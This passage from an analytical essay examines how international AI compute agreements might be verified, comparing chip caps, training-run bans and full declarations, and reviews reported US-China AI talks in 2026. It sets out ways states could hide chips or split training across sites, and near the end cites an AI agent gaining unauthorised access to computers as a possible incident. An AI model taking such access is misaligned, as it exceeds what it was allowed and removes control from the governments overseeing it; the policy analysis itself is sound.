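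Verification tools can also outlast the agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that someone could misuse verification mechanisms, and that research on them could help people evade them. For instance, a register of chip locations would still be a list of targets after the state that compiled it left the agreement.

### Twenty units under a cap of a hundred

Suppose an agreement limits each state to 100 units of compute. One state has 20 and its rival has 90, and each proves only that it has no more than 100. If the rival already thought the weaker state had between 10 and 60 units, it learns nothing from the proof. But if it thought any number from 0 to 200 was equally likely, its average estimate falls from 100 to 50. Proving compliance with a cap therefore exposes a bluff only to the extent that the rival thought the state might be above the cap.

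The stronger state might prove more than the agreement requires, for example that it has at least 80 units. If strong states usually did this, staying silent would mark a state as weak, as in the unravelling example. An agreement can't easily prevent such voluntary proofs, even if it limits what states have to prove.

The weaker state could seal its chip total in a cryptographic commitment, a string that fixes the number without revealing it, and use a standard method to prove that the number is no more than 100. It would have to mix a long random number into the commitment, because otherwise its rival could calculate the string for every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The harder problem is showing that the state has no other chips, which the proof cannot do because it covers only the number the state chose to seal.

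Harack and colleagues explain that a state can easily prove it has something by showing it, but will struggle to prove it has nothing more. The usual solution is to account for every unit the state has acquired. Suppose factory and customs records show that the weaker state has made or imported 25 units, and it shows inspectors the remains of 5 that have worn out. To prove that none of the other 20 are at a secret site, it has to show them all, so the inspectors learn how many it has.

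A neutral data centre might avoid this. The rival would submit its secret list of the chips it believed the state had obtained, and the state would submit its inventory. The centre would report only whether the inventory included every chip on the rival's list and contained no more than 100 units. Neither side would see the other's list. The check would miss chips that the rival had never heard of, and the two sides would have to agree on the question in advance. If the rival could keep changing the limit, to 50 and then 25, for example, it would need at most seven answers to find the exact total.

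The state could also borrow from the MX plan by setting aside 100 closed sites, each too small for more than one unit, and letting inspectors search everywhere else. The inspectors would learn that the state had at most 100 units, but not how many sites were in use. The 80 empty sites would have to use as much power and give off as much heat as the full ones, which would be expensive. Inspectors would also have to enter military bases and government offices, which Iraq resisted.

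A state far below the cap may need hardly any inspection. The weaker state in this example would have to hide more than 80 units, four times as many as it openly had, before it broke the agreement, and its rival would probably notice that many. If the cap were 10 million H100-equivalents, the published estimates of Chinese compute, which run up to 4.6 million, would already be good evidence that China was complying, apart from chips it might be renting abroad. The United States would face stricter inspections because it would be closer to the limit or above it. But such a high cap would do little to restrain China, so the United States would probably want a lower one.

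### Caps, bans and full declarations

A ban on particular training runs seems to require less of a laggard, because it restricts how chips are used rather than how many there are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a ban, to be led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times the upper limit.

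A state could break the limit of 10²⁴ calculations with very few chips. An H100 running at half its maximum speed performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ calculations in 30 days, so about 390 of them could reach the limit in a month. If China has the 2.7 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated, inspectors could rule out a forbidden run only if they were sure that fewer than one in every 7,000 chips was missing from their records.

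Scher and colleagues propose an agreement to locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the prohibited level of training compute. A cheater could link 25 such groups and finish in a month if training across separate sites lost little efficiency, which is the worst case that Harack and colleagues plan for.

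The draft therefore exposes almost as much as a full declaration would. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would cost the United States its technological lead. A higher limit would expose less. If the limit were 10²⁷ calculations, reaching it in a month would take about 390,000 H100s, so inspectors could overlook many thousands of chips without missing a run of that size.

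*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, states that all compute above some threshold must be verified. It covers only powerful AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to break an agreement. If they could, the records would have to cover millions of machines in homes and offices.

The table shows what a state with 20 units would reveal under each kind of agreement, assuming that the verification worked as planned.

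| Agreement | What the state proves | What its rival learns about its strength | What its rival learns about targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100 units, with the total sealed | It has no more than 100 | Little, unless the rival thought it had more than 100 | Little, unless inspectors have to search for hidden chips |
| Ban on very large training runs | It has no hidden group of chips big enough for one | A rough upper limit on its hidden chips | Probably the largest sites, which satellites can already see |
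| Ban on fairly small training runs | Almost every chip is under monitoring | Close to its exact total | Most sites, unless it can hide monitored chips in containers |
| Full declaration | What it has and where | Its exact total | Every declared site |

A laggard that fears exposure more than cheating by the leader should prefer a cap or a high limit on training runs, even though looser accounting makes it easier for the leader to hide a forbidden run. The leader also has a reason to dislike close monitoring of training, because the records would contain its best methods.

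### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI under this arrangement in September 2026, as part of wider trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to keep discussing the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

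On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither that exchange nor the incident channel would require a state to count its chips or admit inspectors. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. The governments set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

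Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Compliance would also be extremely hard to check. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of work, states would have only a limited ability to verify compliance with rules about AI in weapons.

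Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to notify each other of accidents, but not to agree on comprehensive AI rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country might trigger an alert. A government that sent such an alert would reveal what its models could do and admit that it had lost control of them. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.
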